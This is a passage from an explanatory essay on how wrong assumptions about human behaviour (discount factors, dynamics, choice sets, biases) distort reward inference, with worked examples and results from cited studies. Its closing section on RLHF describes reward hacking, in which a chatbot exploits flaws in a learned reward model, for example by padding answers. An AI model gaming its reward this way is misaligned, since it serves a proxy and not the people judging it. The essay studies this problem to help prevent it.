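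This example matters less than it seems to, because a person who barely cares loses little from a mistake. Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the simplest proof concerns only rewards close to zero. Requiring all reward functions to have a certain size doesn't remove the problem, since nearly all of that size may come from parts that don't affect how policies compare. But the parts that do affect it are then small, so the person still has little at stake. The distance doesn't reflect this because it rescales every reward function before comparing them.

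### A discount factor that is almost right

A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose a woman can go home directly, for a reward of 0, or by way of a shop. Getting to the shop gives her r₁ and going home from there gives her r₂, so the detour is worth r₁ + γr₂, where γ is her discount factor. Her γ is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.95. She takes the detour as often as a noisy chooser would if it were worth 1.

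| Explanation | r₁ | r₂ | Detour's value at the assumed 0.95 | Detour's value at the true 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes going to the shop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| She hates getting there and loves going home from it | −94 | 100 | 1 | −4 |

The observer can't distinguish the two explanations, because both make the detour worth 1 at the discount factor the observer assumes. If the first is true and the observer settles on the second, a machine that later acts for her with the correct discount factor will skip the shop. A better estimate of her discount factor doesn't rule this out. If the observer assumes 0.901, rewards of −4,504 and 5,000 lead to the same mistake.

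Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4 extends this to every environment in which actions make a difference. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function would be. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an observer can't expect to get the discount factor exactly right.

The same thing happens if the observer is wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose a person keeps walking right on a dry floor, but the observer believes the floor is slippery, so that anyone who tries to go right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Under that belief, two explanations fit the person's choice equally well. She may enjoy going straight right, or she may hate it but enjoy the diagonal slips so much that trying to go right is worth it on average. These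 explanations imply opposite preferences about walking right on the dry floor, where she never slips.

### One unknown number or thousands

Hong and colleagues also gave the observer a wrong discount factor and found that small errors did little harm. The two groups' results are compatible because the groups made different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | Those described by chosen parameters, with a unique best fit | Any, unless the observer can restrict them |
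| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Type of guarantee | Average over data sets | Every possible reward function |
| Small error in the discount factor | Small error, if behavior is log-concave | Possibly a very large error |

In the shop example, the strange explanation depends on two large rewards that nearly cancel out. If the observer knows that r₂ is 0, the wrong discount factor causes no error. If they know instead that r₁ is 0, they infer an r₂ of 1.05 when the true value is 1.11, an error of about 5%. In the grid experiments, the observer similarly knew everything about the reward except the value of the goal.

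Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a unique best fit fails in most real problems, and that nobody has established when the log-concavity assumption should hold. They also object to measuring error by the squared distance between parameters. Multiplying every reward by ten moves the parameters a long way without changing how policies are ranked. A tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

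Their standard is strict, since a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if nobody would ever have either of them. They accept that outside knowledge can help. For example, if we know that only one move in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best, so an error in it may be harmless.

The optimistic result therefore applies when the observer knows the form of the reward and needs only to fill in a few numbers. But researchers often turn to reward learning because they can't write the reward function down, and then they are less able to rule out the strange explanations. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their guarantee where its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices.

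### Options the person never considered

The observer can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

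To see how much harm such mistakes do, they simulated people who demonstrated routes across four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred the person's rewards by assuming a different set. The regret in the table is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real set, so a negative number means the mistake helped. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. There were 24 cases of each kind.

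| Routes the robot thinks the person considered | Did the person consider the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones, and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones, and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones, and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot's mistake often made no difference to what it did. But in the last row, the regret reached 24.7 in one case. The person had considered only bad routes and picked the least bad, while the robot compared her route only with better ones. It therefore inferred that she wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

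The first two rows use the same two sets, with the person's and the robot's exchanged. The person makes the same choice from either set, so the exchange turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero whenever the person's choice is the same from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair exchanged.

They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that a person considered more options than she did. If the robot includes everything she considered, and at least two of those options differ in value, it can compare her choice with at least one worse option. This doesn't help with the peanuts, because the shopper noticed only one pack.

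Freedman and colleagues drew most of these sets at random, so the averages don't show how often real people would mislead a robot. They also tried one realistic bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests a place to finish. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava instead, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

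### Learning the bias from examples

An observer could try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Behavior alone can't reveal both the planner and the reward, so the observer needs cases where the reward is known. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a network on such cases to predict behavior from rewards, then searched for the reward that best explained new behavior. They concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

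In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer reward directly from behavior, without modeling the planner. They prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the inferred reward is as good as the behavior allows. On Shah and colleagues' test problems, which include six kinds of biased behavior and noisy versions of each, the method recovered nearly all the available reward after training on 5,000 examples.

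It also worked for simulated robot arms. In one test, the demonstrating arm gestured towards where an object should go without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstration made no progress. An observer can also learn from behavior that is consistently wrong. If an arm always reaches for the point opposite its goal, the observer can learn this rule from examples with known goals and then reverse it.

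The method needs examples from many tasks and situations. With demonstrations that circled around the wrong place, it closed 93% of the distance in a simple reaching task after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled situations each. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled situations each, it closed 50% in the reaching task and only 2% in a harder task that required picking up an object. When the robot later explored situations that the labels didn't cover, the learned reward sometimes favored the wrong behavior.

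Two assumptions remain: that someone knows the true reward in the training cases, and that people behave the same way in new ones. Both were true by design for the simulated arms. With people, researchers can create known rewards by paying them, as Caplin and colleagues did when they asked students to choose between sums of money. But a student who stops searching too early when a few dollars are at stake may not make the same mistake when choosing a pension, and nobody can label the pension choices with their true reward without already knowing what is good for the student.

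People's mistakes also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning what to do, whereas most earlier methods assume that behavior stays fixed. It still makes assumptions about how the person learns, but weaker ones than earlier work on learners, which required them to be noisily optimal or to always take the action that currently looked best.

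### Reward models for chatbots

Companies that train chatbots on people's comparisons usually assume noisy choice too. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the standard method fits a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. This is Xing's formula with attention fixed at 1 and no other reasons for a choice, so the odds of preferring one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. The fitted model gives each answer a single score without indicating its uncertainty, and it can learn to reward features that happen to accompany good answers.

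The formula leaves out what people believe about the system they are judging. Suppose someone compares two routes for a robot, a short one along a cliff and a longer one. She may prefer the short route if she thinks the robot is agile and the longer one if she thinks it is clumsy, although she wants the same thing in both cases. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study with human participants in which such beliefs significantly affected preferences, and simple interventions changed the beliefs. The paper also proves a limit on the trained system's error, which depends on how far people's beliefs are from an ideal set. In simulations, it was often a mistake for people to assume that the system would act optimally.

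Training a chatbot to maximize the learned reward can turn a modest error into a serious one. Suppose people accept 80% of the long answers in the training data and 40% of the short ones, because the long ones tend to contain more information. A reward model that scores longer answers higher predicts these judgments fairly well. But a chatbot trained to maximize that reward may pad every answer, and people may accept only 30% of padded answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that errors can grow in this way, and gives an example in which acceptance falls even though the reward looked accurate in training.

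The training method affects how much a wrong formula matters. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without first fitting a separate reward model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that the loss under DPO grows at least in proportion to the error in the preference formula, while the loss with a separate reward model grows at most with the square of the error. For an error of 0.08, which the paper considers typical of human raters, these bounds are about 0.08 and 0.006, before multiplying by constants that may differ. The advantage of a separate reward model depends on that model being large enough. In simulations, the advantage grew with the error for networks at least 1,024 units wide, but at 256 units both methods deteriorated about equally.

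DPO can also go wrong when the formula is exactly right. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) traces the problem to the limited set of reward functions that the chatbot being trained can represent. If the true one isn't in that set, DPO picks the one that best fits the comparisons, giving more weight to those that appear more often in the data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats all such exploitation of a flawed reward as decision-making with a misspecified model. It discusses, as one remedy, lowering the reward wherever the estimate is less trustworthy, so that the chatbot gains less from exploiting errors there. This helps with answers unlike any that people have compared, but it helps less if people consistently preferred long answers for the wrong reason, because more such comparisons would make the estimate look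 more certain without correcting it.
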